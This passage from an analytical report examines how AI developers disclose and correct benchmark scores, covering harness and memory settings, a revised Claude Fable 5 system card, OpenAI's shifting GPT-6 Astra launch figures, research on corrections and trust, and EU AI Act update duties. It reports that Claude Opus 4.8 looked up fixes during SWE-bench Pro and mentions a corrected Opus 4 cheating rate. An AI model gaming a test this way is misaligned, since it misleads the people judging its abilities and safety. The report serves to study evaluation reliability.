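| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
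| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented server faults in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while server faults fell by 1.6 points, so fewer faults can explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from the model solving tasks in ways that need a lot of memory.

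A resource limit can also favour one model over another. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard software packages and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models avoid the problem by writing the mathematics from scratch.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, but gave no significance test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems and found a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between identical runs. If Anthropic's runs were about as noisy, the standard error of its comparison would be around 1 point, so the gain could be partly chance. But the score rose with each increase in memory, which makes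 a real effect more likely.

Anthropic recommends treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the testers documented and matched their settings. That seems reasonable, and it means a move to slightly larger machines needs only a note stating how much memory each task is guaranteed and the limit at which the server stops the task. If the servers wrongly stopped some attempts, however, the developer has found an error and should re-run those tasks.

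A developer should also state when it has left tasks out. A one-line note lets readers calculate how much the missing tasks could change the score. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the other 23.

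Access to information can affect scores more than memory does. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built an AI agent to audit transcripts from SWE-bench Pro, another test of software problems. The agent found that Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor hid each project's version history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

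Those attempts make up about 55% of all the tasks, yet the score fell by only 14 points, so Opus 4.8 could probably have solved most of them without looking up the answer. The original 87.1% was an accurate share of tasks passed, but it overstated the model's ability to fix unfamiliar bugs. A developer that has published such a score should add the result from the sealed environment and put a warning beside the old one.

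An open-weight model's scores may also depend on who hosts it. A host may compress the model to save memory or set a lower limit on the length of its answers, and either could reduce its scores. When a model's maker has no service of its own, ARC Prize tests the model through another public host, so the result applies to that host's version. Chauvin and colleagues didn't measure scores in their monitoring, so it is unclear how much results differ between hosts. A developer can't test every host, but it can report which one it used for each score.

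### The rewritten Claude Fable 5 card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and revised its system card two days later, after changing one of the model's safeguards. The card also covers Claude Mythos 5, which is built on the same model and is for a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 is for the public and has extra classifiers that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and copying the model through its outputs.

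The June change concerned the classifier for frontier AI development, which Anthropic had added to avoid helping other developers build dangerous systems faster. In the new version, a request that triggers it goes to a Claude Opus model instead. Anthropic (2026) listed the resulting edits in the changelog:

- It rewrote the description of the safeguard.
- It deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, calling it no longer relevant.
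- It deleted the word "further" from a passage that had implied this safeguard was different in kind from the others.
- It kept a discussion of the model's welfare under the first version and marked it as applying to that version.

Anthropic handled the welfare passage well, because readers can still see which system the concerns were about. It should have treated the footnote the same way. The footnote no longer described the current product, but it was part of what the company had published about the system it released on 9 June. The changelog doesn't quote the footnote, so readers need an old copy to read it. Moving it to an appendix would have kept the main text up to date without losing the record.

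The same changelog corrects the label "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The correction is substantive because "Mythos" refers to the model without the extra safeguards and "Fable" to the model with them. A reader who relied on the wrong label would have misjudged what the public version could do.

Fable 5's results also depend on a second model. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at release. The card therefore reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity. The API blocks these requests by default, so the same prompt can get an answer in the app and a refusal through the API.

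Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. If the fallback worked as the card describes, app users then started getting Opus 5's answers to these requests, and Fable 5's published cybersecurity results no longer described the product, without Anthropic having to alter Fable 5 or its classifiers. The results for Mythos 5 weren't affected, which is a good reason to publish scores both with and without safeguards.

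### Reopening a safety conclusion

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is evidence about a model with the tools it had in that test. If better tools appear after release, the developer may have to reconsider whether the model is too weak to cause serious harm. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a model's setup can change its score. Two ordinary settings almost tripled Sol's score on the public games, and TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

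OpenAI investigated Sol's low score because it was puzzled that a model that had solved open math problems could barely play simple games. A developer has less reason to suspect a low score on a weapons test, because it hopes for one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* acknowledges that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. That post is about faulty coding tasks, but a harness that makes a model forget its plans could mislead a safety team in the same way.

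Developers can't repeat every risk assessment whenever somebody publishes a new tool. Whether they should reopen one depends first on whether its conclusion relied on the model lacking a capability. The Fable 5 card contains a conclusion of each kind. In the one that didn't rely on this, Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and relies on safeguards to prevent it. Better tools would not overturn that judgment, though Anthropic might need to check that the safeguards still work when people use those tools.

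Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It reasoned partly that the model is weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors. A tool that helped models notice and fix mistakes in long projects would weaken that argument, even if nobody had tried it on biology. Anthropic should then repeat the relevant tests with the tool.

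The developer should also consider how close the model came to the threshold. Suppose a company regards 40% on some test as dangerous. If its model scored 15%, a tool that triples scores on similar work is reason enough to repeat the test. A model that scored 5% would need an eightfold gain to reach the threshold. The company can use this calculation only to decide when to re-test, because a gain on one test may not carry over to another.

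Chollet's rule about harnesses makes sense for measuring general intelligence but not for assessing misuse. The hand-built harness scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, so its high score was poor evidence of general ability. But someone who wants to build a weapon needs to succeed at only one task and may spend months on a custom harness. Safety testers should therefore count results from any specialised tool that a plausible attacker could build or obtain.

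Anthropic's policy, as the card describes it, requires a new public risk analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than every model the company has already analysed. An old model given much better tools could pose the same problem without triggering the rule. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a natural place to reconsider old conclusions, but the company shouldn't wait for the next scheduled report if a new tool might take a model over a threshold.

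### Rows, notes and new assessments

The size of the effect and the claim that the score supports should determine what the developer publishes.

| Change in settings | What to publish |
|---|---|
| A new harness that customers can use and that clearly changes the score | An added row, with the harness and effort level |
| A new default harness or effort level in the product | An added row for the new default |
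| A safeguard that now blocks or redirects different requests | Added rows for the affected tests, with the old text kept and dated |
| A safeguard removed, or access without it opened to many more people | A new risk assessment |
| A tool that could take the model over a danger threshold | A new risk assessment |
| More memory, another host or new test software, with no clear effect on scores | A note of the new settings |

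A developer can leave its table of results unchanged only in the case described in the last row, so it needs some evidence that the effect of the change is small. It can run a sample of tasks several times at the old and new settings, as METR did when it changed its test software. The kind of log entry that Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger requires would show that a setting had changed, but not whether the published scores still apply.

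A change in test settings can require a developer both to add a row to its results table and to reassess the model's safety. OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models use retained reasoning and compaction, because these settings match what its users get. Those users include people who might misuse the models. If OpenAI judged an older model safe because it scored poorly on dangerous-capability tests run without these settings, it should rerun the tests with them if customers can still use the model.

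## Do revisions cost trust or earn it?

A developer that corrects every error it finds will repeatedly admit mistakes to its readers. In experiments on journalists and scientists, admitting an error lowers trust slightly compared with nobody hearing about it, but raises trust somewhat compared with denying it. Nearly all of that research concerns people who retracted claims that had benefited them. Companies also revise scores in their own favour, and OpenAI made both kinds of revision within about a day of launching GPT-6 Astra.

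### The GPT-6 Astra launch post

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, took it down, and put it back up later that afternoon with some scores changed. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that some figures were still changing the next day. OpenAI later changed a few of them again. The figures below are percentages, and the last column shows whether the first change helped or hurt Astra, either directly or by comparison.

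| Result | First copy | Values Forlini found afterwards | Later copy | First change made Astra look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2, then 4.2 | 4.2 | Better |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4, then 12.2 | 12.2 | Worse |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78, then 83 | 87.8 | Better |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5, then 83 | 83 | Better |
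| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 | Worse |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 | Worse |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 | Worse |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 | Better |

Four of the eight changes helped Astra and four hurt it. TNW still judged that the changes mostly favored Astra, which is fair if they are weighted by how much readers would notice them. The edit took almost ten points off a rival's score in mathematics, which OpenAI highlighted at the top of its post. It also halved Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model makes things up. Sol's reported rate fell too, but it went from 2.9 times Astra's rate to 4.7 times.

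Most of these changes are absent from the later copy, which keeps only the higher HealthBench scores for Anthropic's two models and Astra's extra 0.2 points in coding. Readers who relied on news coverage could easily have missed this, since TNW reported that Fable 5.1's mathematics score had settled at 83%.

OpenAI said in its defence that most tests have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the exact model version, harness and run. It told Forlini it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. Noise could explain part of the FrontierMath changes. Each score matches a whole number of correct answers on the 41 private problems in Tier 4, so Fable 5.1 seems to have gone from 36 correct to 32, then 34, then back to 36. But if two runs differ by four problems, the sensible response is to average them.

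Noise is a less convincing explanation for the hallucination rates. Both fell by between two and three points and then returned to exactly their old values, which looks more like a switch between two sets of settings or two versions of the test. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, complained that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and doesn't give the number of test items. With 1,000 items, random variation between runs would have a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points, far too little to explain a fall from 4.2% to 2%, but with 100 items it could be as much as 2 points.

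Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", re-running tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They pointed out that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. But Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores didn't surprise him, because the model version, settings, harness and grading are usually still changing in the last days before a launch.

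Chen proposed an industry norm that companies report what changed about a test whenever they revise a score. The norm would help whichever interpretation is right, because an honest company could show that it had a good reason, and a company that was re-running tests to get better scores would have to admit it or lie. OpenAI's launch post has no changelog and no explanation at all for the hallucination rates.

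OpenAI came closest to following the norm with ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In a footnote to the later copy, OpenAI explains that Sol's 5.5% is an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit, which customers using maximum effort wouldn't face, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. However, OpenAI had earlier told Forlini that it was considering a return to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol. Both statements may be true, but the footnote suggests that 5.5% understates what customers get, while the earlier statement suggests that 11.5% overstates it. A company that explains a revision should give one explanation and put it next to the score.

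OpenAI also gave several explanations for taking the post down. It first blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. That can't have helped its credibility, although nobody seems to have measured whether the episode made readers trust OpenAI less. The best evidence on such effects comes from other fields.

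### Corrections in the news

Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, tested what happens when a news organisation retracts a story. They showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. Each participant then saw a second feed with a retraction from the CBC, a tweet from somebody else questioning the story, both, or neither.

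The table shows how each group differed from the one that heard nothing more about the story. Participants rated the claim and their trust in the CBC on four-point scales.

| Second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outside criticism | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction and criticism, retraction read first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Retraction and criticism, criticism read first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

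The retraction greatly reduced belief in the claim. Without it, 63.3% of participants thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate, compared with 19.0% of those who saw it. Effects measured on different scales can be compared using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The gain in accuracy had a d of 0.91, while the loss of trust had a d of 0.12, which most researchers would call small.

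Even so, an outlet that cared only about its trust rating would have done best to keep quiet. If nobody else noticed the mistake, its rating would stay the same if it kept quiet and fall by 0.11 points if it retracted the story. If a critic did notice, the rating would fall by 0.06 points if the outlet kept quiet and by at least 0.14 if it retracted the story. Retracting first didn't measurably help.

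That comparison is somewhat unfair to the retraction. The CBC's tweet admitted that its reporting had fallen short of its standards, whereas the critic only asked why it had relied on such an unreliable source. A critic who proved the story false would probably have damaged trust more. The experiment also used a single story from an outlet that few Americans know well. It measured trust right after the second feed, so it couldn't show what happens when readers find out months later that an outlet knew about a mistake and said nothing.

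Trust fell most among people who had trusted the media most, which makes sense because they had the most trust to lose. A correction may likewise disappoint a company's most loyal customers more than its critics.

Some of the loss of trust may have little to do with admitting fault. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile with 1,472 participants. Political fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but also made them trust the news less. The effect was strongest when the fact-check contradicted a claim that suited their politics. Learning that a false claim was circulating may therefore be enough to make people warier of the news in general.

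Members of the team behind the CBC experiment argued in an article for Nieman Lab that news organisations should accept a short-term loss of credibility to inform their readers. Their results support the argument on ethical grounds but don't show that the loss is only short-term.

### Scientists who admit mistakes

Research on scientists looks more encouraging. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate an unnamed researcher who had published an interesting result, then to rate the researcher again after reading about later events. The table gives the change in each rating as Cohen's d.

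| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else repeated the study and got the same result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| The researcher repeated it, failed to get the result, and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| The researcher repeated it, failed to get the result, and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| The researcher moved on to other questions | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Researchers who published a failure to repeat their own result gained as much in perceived ability as those whose result was confirmed by somebody else, and more in perceived ethics. People also believed the original result less, as they should. Researchers who never re-examined their result got the lowest ratings, although a smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers judged them less harshly. Participants saw these outcomes one after another with almost no other information, so the survey probably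 reflects their ideals better than how they would react to a scientist in a real dispute.

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) used the more realistic format of invented interviews with a psychologist about an old study. In the first experiment, with 337 participants, the psychologist either doubted the old findings or insisted that they were right. Participants rated the psychologist who expressed doubt higher on integrity and benevolence, but there was no significant difference in perceived expertise. Because the experiment compared only these two responses, it was unclear whether doubt had raised the ratings or insistence had lowered them.

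The second experiment settled this by adding a group whose interview didn't raise the matter. On a six-point scale, these participants gave the credibility of the psychologist's future work 4.24, almost the same as the 4.28 from those who read an admission of doubt. Participants who read that he had no doubts gave it 3.63. So the admission did no harm, but the clearest finding was that insisting on being right did. (Both experiments excluded participants who had misunderstood the interview, which in the first meant dropping about a fifth of those who finished. Real readers skim too, so the effects would probably be weaker outside the laboratory.)

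A promise to do better helped more than an admission did. When a psychologist planned to adopt reforms such as sharing data, participants rated the credibility of his future work at 4.31, compared with 3.76 when he was undecided and 3.46 when he refused. The number of reforms he promised made no difference in the first experiment.

The kind of mistake may also matter. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a science blogger who admitted overgeneralising a result gained in perceived integrity but lost in perceived expertise. They suggest that readers saw this as carelessness that could happen again, whereas the psychologist in their own research had learned better methods since his study. If that is right, OpenAI would lose more trust by admitting that it had misconfigured a HealthBench run than Epoch AI would by reporting that better tools had helped it find many faulty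 problems in FrontierMath.

Scientists seem to overestimate how much a failed replication will damage their reputation. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to repeat a well-known finding. Some imagined that the finding was their own and predicted how colleagues would judge them. Others imagined that it was somebody else's and gave their own judgement. On a five-point scale of reputational damage, the predictions averaged 2.87 and the judgements 2.24. Some of that gap may come from people overrating their own generosity. Those judging somebody else rated the damage at 2.09 on average when the scientist admitted being wrong, and 2.38 when the scientist didn't.

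These are all opinions about imaginary people, whereas Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, measured what scientists do by counting citations after real retractions. They compared 45,039 earlier papers by authors who had retracted a single paper with other papers that had been cited equally often until then. When somebody else had reported the problem, citations to the author's earlier work fell by 6.9% a year on average, and by 12.5% after five or more years. There was no significant loss when the authors had reported it themselves.

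The loss affected about 26 earlier papers per author. After five years, those papers together were losing 5.4 citations a year, nearly twice the average loss for the retracted paper itself. But Lu and colleagues couldn't randomly assign authors to report their own errors, and they acknowledge that self-reported errors may have been more innocent. An author who has invented data is unlikely to report it to the journal. Some of the apparent benefit of self-reporting may therefore come from fraud being penalized in the other cases.

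### Why the findings differ

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compared admitting an error with different alternatives. In the CBC experiment, the comparison group never learned that anything was wrong. In the studies of failed replications, the audience already knew about the problem and judged how the scientist responded. Only the second experiment by Altenmüller and colleagues included both silence and denial, and admitting the error did as well as silence and better than denial. A developer deciding whether to publish a correction therefore has to consider how likely someone else is to find the error.

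It also matters who tells readers about a revision. OpenAI changed its launch post itself, but the public learned of the changes from a journalist, so OpenAI was embarrassed at being found out and got little credit for the fixes. Once people have seen an error, how it is corrected may not matter much. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) tested an AI assistant that corrected human advisers, either unprompted or on request. Neither approach significantly changed how much trust the advisers lost through their mistakes.

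None of these experiments tested a correction that made its author look better. That is a serious gap, because companies have an obvious reason to publish such corrections, and readers should treat them differently from corrections that make a company look worse. For example, suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be even-handed or selective. An even-handed developer publicly corrects 90% of the errors it finds, while a selective one corrects 90% of those that had lowered its scores but only 10% of those that had raised them. If the developer corrects an error that had raised its score, the probability that it is even-handed rises from 50% to 90%. If it corrects an error that had lowered its score, the probability stays at 50%, because both kinds of developer are equally likely to publish that correction.

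By that reasoning, Anthropic deserved some credit for correcting Opus 4's understated cheating rate. OpenAI's upward correction of Astra's HealthBench score was just as necessary, but it gave readers no new reason to trust the company.

The experiments also tested only one correction at a time. Lu and colleagues found that authors with several retractions lost more citations than those with one, so repeated errors probably do more harm. But a count of corrections is a poor guide to quality unless readers know how hard a publisher looks for mistakes. In the same data, papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* were almost ten times as likely as other papers to be retracted, probably in part because so many people read and check them. METR's well-documented revisions of its time horizons make its estimates more credible. Unexplained changes make estimates less credible, as when a hallucination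 rate halves in an afternoon and returns to its old value the next day.

Finally, the studies measured trust in different things. A correction is supposed to destroy confidence in the old number, and it usually does. Retracted papers lost more than 80% of their citations whether or not the authors had reported the problem themselves. But a good correction can preserve confidence in the publisher's other work. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, a project in which researchers described losing confidence in their own findings, reports that scientists may worry that correcting one part of a study will discredit parts the error didn't affect. A developer with hundreds of scores in one card has the same problem. It can help by stating which results the error affected and how it knows that the others are sound.

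### What users do with a published score

A correction matters only to people who would have relied on the old number. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, measured how much people rely on such numbers. In their first experiment, 1,994 participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some participants read beforehand that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and others got no figure. All participants saw the same predictions and learned halfway through that the model had been right 80% of the time so far.

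Before that feedback, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer, compared with about 1% afterwards. Nearly all the clear differences in the first half were between people who had read 90% or 95% and people who had read a lower figure or none. Most users would therefore probably not notice a correction from 95% to 90%, but one from 90% to 70% could change what they do, especially if they haven't used the model yet.

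Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 participants, showed that seeing a model perform badly can outweigh a good published score. When participants saw the model get only 55% right, whether they had first read a score of 60% or 90% no longer made a significant difference. But a larger gap between published scores, 50% against 90%, still had an effect. No participants saw a published score change, so the experiments can only suggest how people would react to a correction.

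A newer study, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), found even less effect on behaviour. In it, an AI system recommended whether to classify people in photographs as over or under 21. Giving participants information about the system's accuracy moved their estimate of how often its "over 21" recommendations were right from 65.1% to 70.9%, closer to the true figure of 73.3%. But overall they used its advice in much the same way as participants without the information.

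Experience with a model can substitute for corrected scores only if users find out when the model is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

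People trusted the chatbots at first and became wary only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In areas such as medicine or law, users may not see that evidence for months, if ever. A published test result is one of the few substitutes, so corrections to health or legal scores should matter more than corrections to coding scores, because programmers can often run the code to see whether it works. Participants in the first of these experiments were mostly psychology students in their early twenties, and all had only five conversations, so long-term users may judge better.

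Users are also bad at noticing when the model itself changes. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) studied this in *What Lies Beneath?* with two face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, that search for matches to historical photographs. They ran an online experiment in which the model could change between searches without notice, and a two-week diary study with ten regular users of a site for identifying people in Civil War photographs. Users had trouble detecting the changes and formed conflicting theories about how the models differed. A developer therefore can't count on its customers to realise that a card no longer describes the model they are using.

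Telling users about an update seems to help repair trust after failures. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises one study in which notification alone had this effect, and another in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Users may take "update" to mean "improvement", so a notice that doesn't say what got better or worse could restore trust that the system no longer deserves.

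### Trust and warranted trust

The better test of a correction is whether customers then trust the developer about as much as they should, rather than whether they trust it more. Hatherley discusses computational reliabilism, the theory that a user is justified in accepting a system's output if the system is demonstrably reliable. By the same standard, trust in a developer's published scores is warranted if its methods usually produce correct scores and readers have evidence that they do.

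If a developer has been publishing unreliable numbers, a correction should lower confidence in it. The CBC's 0.11-point loss of trust may have been reasonable, since an outlet that publishes a false story about an executioner is probably a little less reliable than its readers had thought. We can't tell from the experiment whether readers lowered their trust too much or too little, because nobody knows how accurate the CBC's other stories were.

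*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) offers a way to measure the difference. It defines false trust as

(answers that people accept but that are wrong) / (all answers that people accept)

In the study, people who saw arguments for and against an AI's answers accepted 57.3% of the answers, and 40.9% of the accepted answers were wrong. That was the best result for any type of explanation tested, which leaves much room for improvement.

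The same measure applies to published scores. Suppose readers accept 100 scores, of which 10 are wrong, so false trust is 10%. If the developer corrects six of the ten, false trust falls to 4%. Now suppose the developer corrects nothing, and readers become cynical and reject half of the scores at random. They accept 50 scores, about five of which are wrong. False trust is still about 10%, and readers have also rejected about 45 correct scores. A survey would record a large drop in trust in the second case, although readers are no better at telling correct scores from wrong ones.

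Surveys can also mislead because people don't always act on the trust they report. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 participants used an interface that set out the evidence for each claim in an AI's answers about research papers. They reported less trust in the AI than with an ordinary interface (d = 0.44), but their reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change. Still, a company that asks customers whether they trust its model card may learn little about whether they use the numbers in it.

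Appearing open can also earn a developer trust that its disclosures don't justify. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which adding citations to AI answers increased trust even when the sources gave weak support, and a changelog could easily have the same effect. Anthropic's changelog for the Opus 4 card looks thorough, but the card still has a caption that contradicts the corrected table. In the first experiment by Altenmüller and colleagues, the psychologist gained as much from promising a few reforms as from promising many, which suggests that readers reward the act of promising without looking closely at what is promised.

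### How far this applies to companies

The finding most applicable to developers is that corrections work on the people who see them. In the CBC experiment, belief in the false claim fell by more than two-thirds, and that effect doesn't seem specific to journalism. A reader who learns that a score was wrong and what the right one is has little reason to keep using the old one, whoever published it. But developers will find it harder to reach readers, because an experiment can show the correction to every participant.

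The effect on trust is harder to predict and could go either way. People expect scientists to care more about the truth than about being right, so a scientist who admits a mistake meets that expectation, but they expect a company to promote its product. A company's admission that hurts sales might therefore impress them more because it is unexpected, or less because they suspect that a lawyer or a journalist forced it. Customers also have more money at stake than the participants in these studies. Yin and colleagues found that a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer did not change how much people trusted a model, but they cautioned that higher stakes might.

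Companies also have more control over their corrections than a scientist facing another laboratory's results. They can wait until they have a better model to announce, publish the correction in a document that few customers read, or correct some errors and leave others. Forlini notes that benchmark scores help AI companies win customers and recruit staff, and that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. Companies therefore have reasons to time their corrections carefully, and readers have reasons to discount conveniently timed ones.

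The analogy is weakest on the chance of getting caught. The citation penalty that Lu and colleagues found applied to errors reported by somebody else, which accounted for about 78% of the retractions in their data. Scientists who stay silent about a mistake therefore run a real risk that others will expose it. A developer's risk is much smaller, because outsiders have rarely published a score to compare with its own. Archived copies can expose an edit, as they did for Forlini, but not an error that the developer never changes. Reputation therefore gives developers a good reason to explain the revisions they make, but only a weak one to reveal errors that nobody else can find.

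## What do laws and codes require?

Developers have little reputational reason to reveal errors that nobody else can find, so legal duties could lead them to disclose more. As of December 2026, however, neither the EU's AI Act nor the new US state laws contain a general duty to correct a wrong test score. They mostly cover safety documents, and require a developer to act when its model changes or when its grounds for considering the model safe have weakened. Almost none of them cover a wrong coding score in a launch post.

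### Keeping documentation up to date in the EU

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The provider doesn't have to publish this documentation, but must make it available to companies that build products on the model and, on request, to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video.

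Providers of models under free and open-source licences are exempt from these documentation duties if they meet certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

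The EU AI Act doesn't specify how quickly a provider must update its documentation. The 2025 Code of Practice adds some detail. Providers can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act, but following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code.

The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keeping their model documentation up to date. When they release an updated version of the same model, they must revise the documentation and keep the earlier editions until ten years after the model went on the market. This preserves both the record and the current description, which public model cards often fail to do. An earlier edition kept this way would still contain a footnote like the one Anthropic deleted from the Claude Fable 5 card, but only regulators could ask to see it.

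### When a developer must update a Model Report

Signatories whose models pose systemic risk also follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. They must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also give more detail than public model cards usually do, including every test result relevant to those risks, an explanation of how the developer ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

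Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to resources have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, additional tools or more computation per answer.
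- The way people use the model or build it into other systems has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments materially undermine the tests' relevance to real use, materially improve testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

The second example covers changes that do not alter the model. If retained reasoning and compaction raised scores on a weapons test as much as they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a developer that had tested without them would probably have to update its report. The fifth example covers faulty tests and the developer's own mistakes.

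The Code doesn't define "materially", but it ties the word to the developer's justification, which partly clarifies its meaning. If a company treats 40% on some test as dangerous and reported a score of 15%, a correction to 17% would barely weaken its justification, but a correction to 38% would remove most of the safety margin and require a new report. Outsiders can't easily judge whether a correction is material when a developer leaves out the old and new values, as Anthropic did when it corrected its DNA screening scores.

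The deadline depends on what prompted the update. If the developer deliberately changed the model, it must reassess the risks and finish the updated report before making the changed version available. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for the update. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate, much as Reynolds recommends for retesting.

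Developers must then give the AI Office access to the new report within five business days of a "confirmed" update, meaning one the company has approved internally. The deadline therefore doesn't limit how long the company takes to investigate an error or approve a correction. A developer can also delay access by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim report containing its justification.

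Samwald and colleagues' Measure 1.2 requires developers to check for problems by running lighter tests throughout a model's life. The developer chooses and justifies when to run them, for example after a certain period, or when it gives the model more tools or opens it to more users.

### The six-month rule and the industry's objection

The Code also has a fixed interval. If a model is among a developer's most capable on the market, the developer must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

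- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model meets the Code's criteria for being similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model on every systemic risk identified.

Material changes already require an update, and unchanged models are exempt, so the six-month rule mainly covers changes that were too small to matter individually. Such changes can add up, like the five successive one-point drops that never triggered a retest. But the rule may seldom apply at the current pace of releases, because once a developer has released several better models, the older one is no longer among its most capable. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6.

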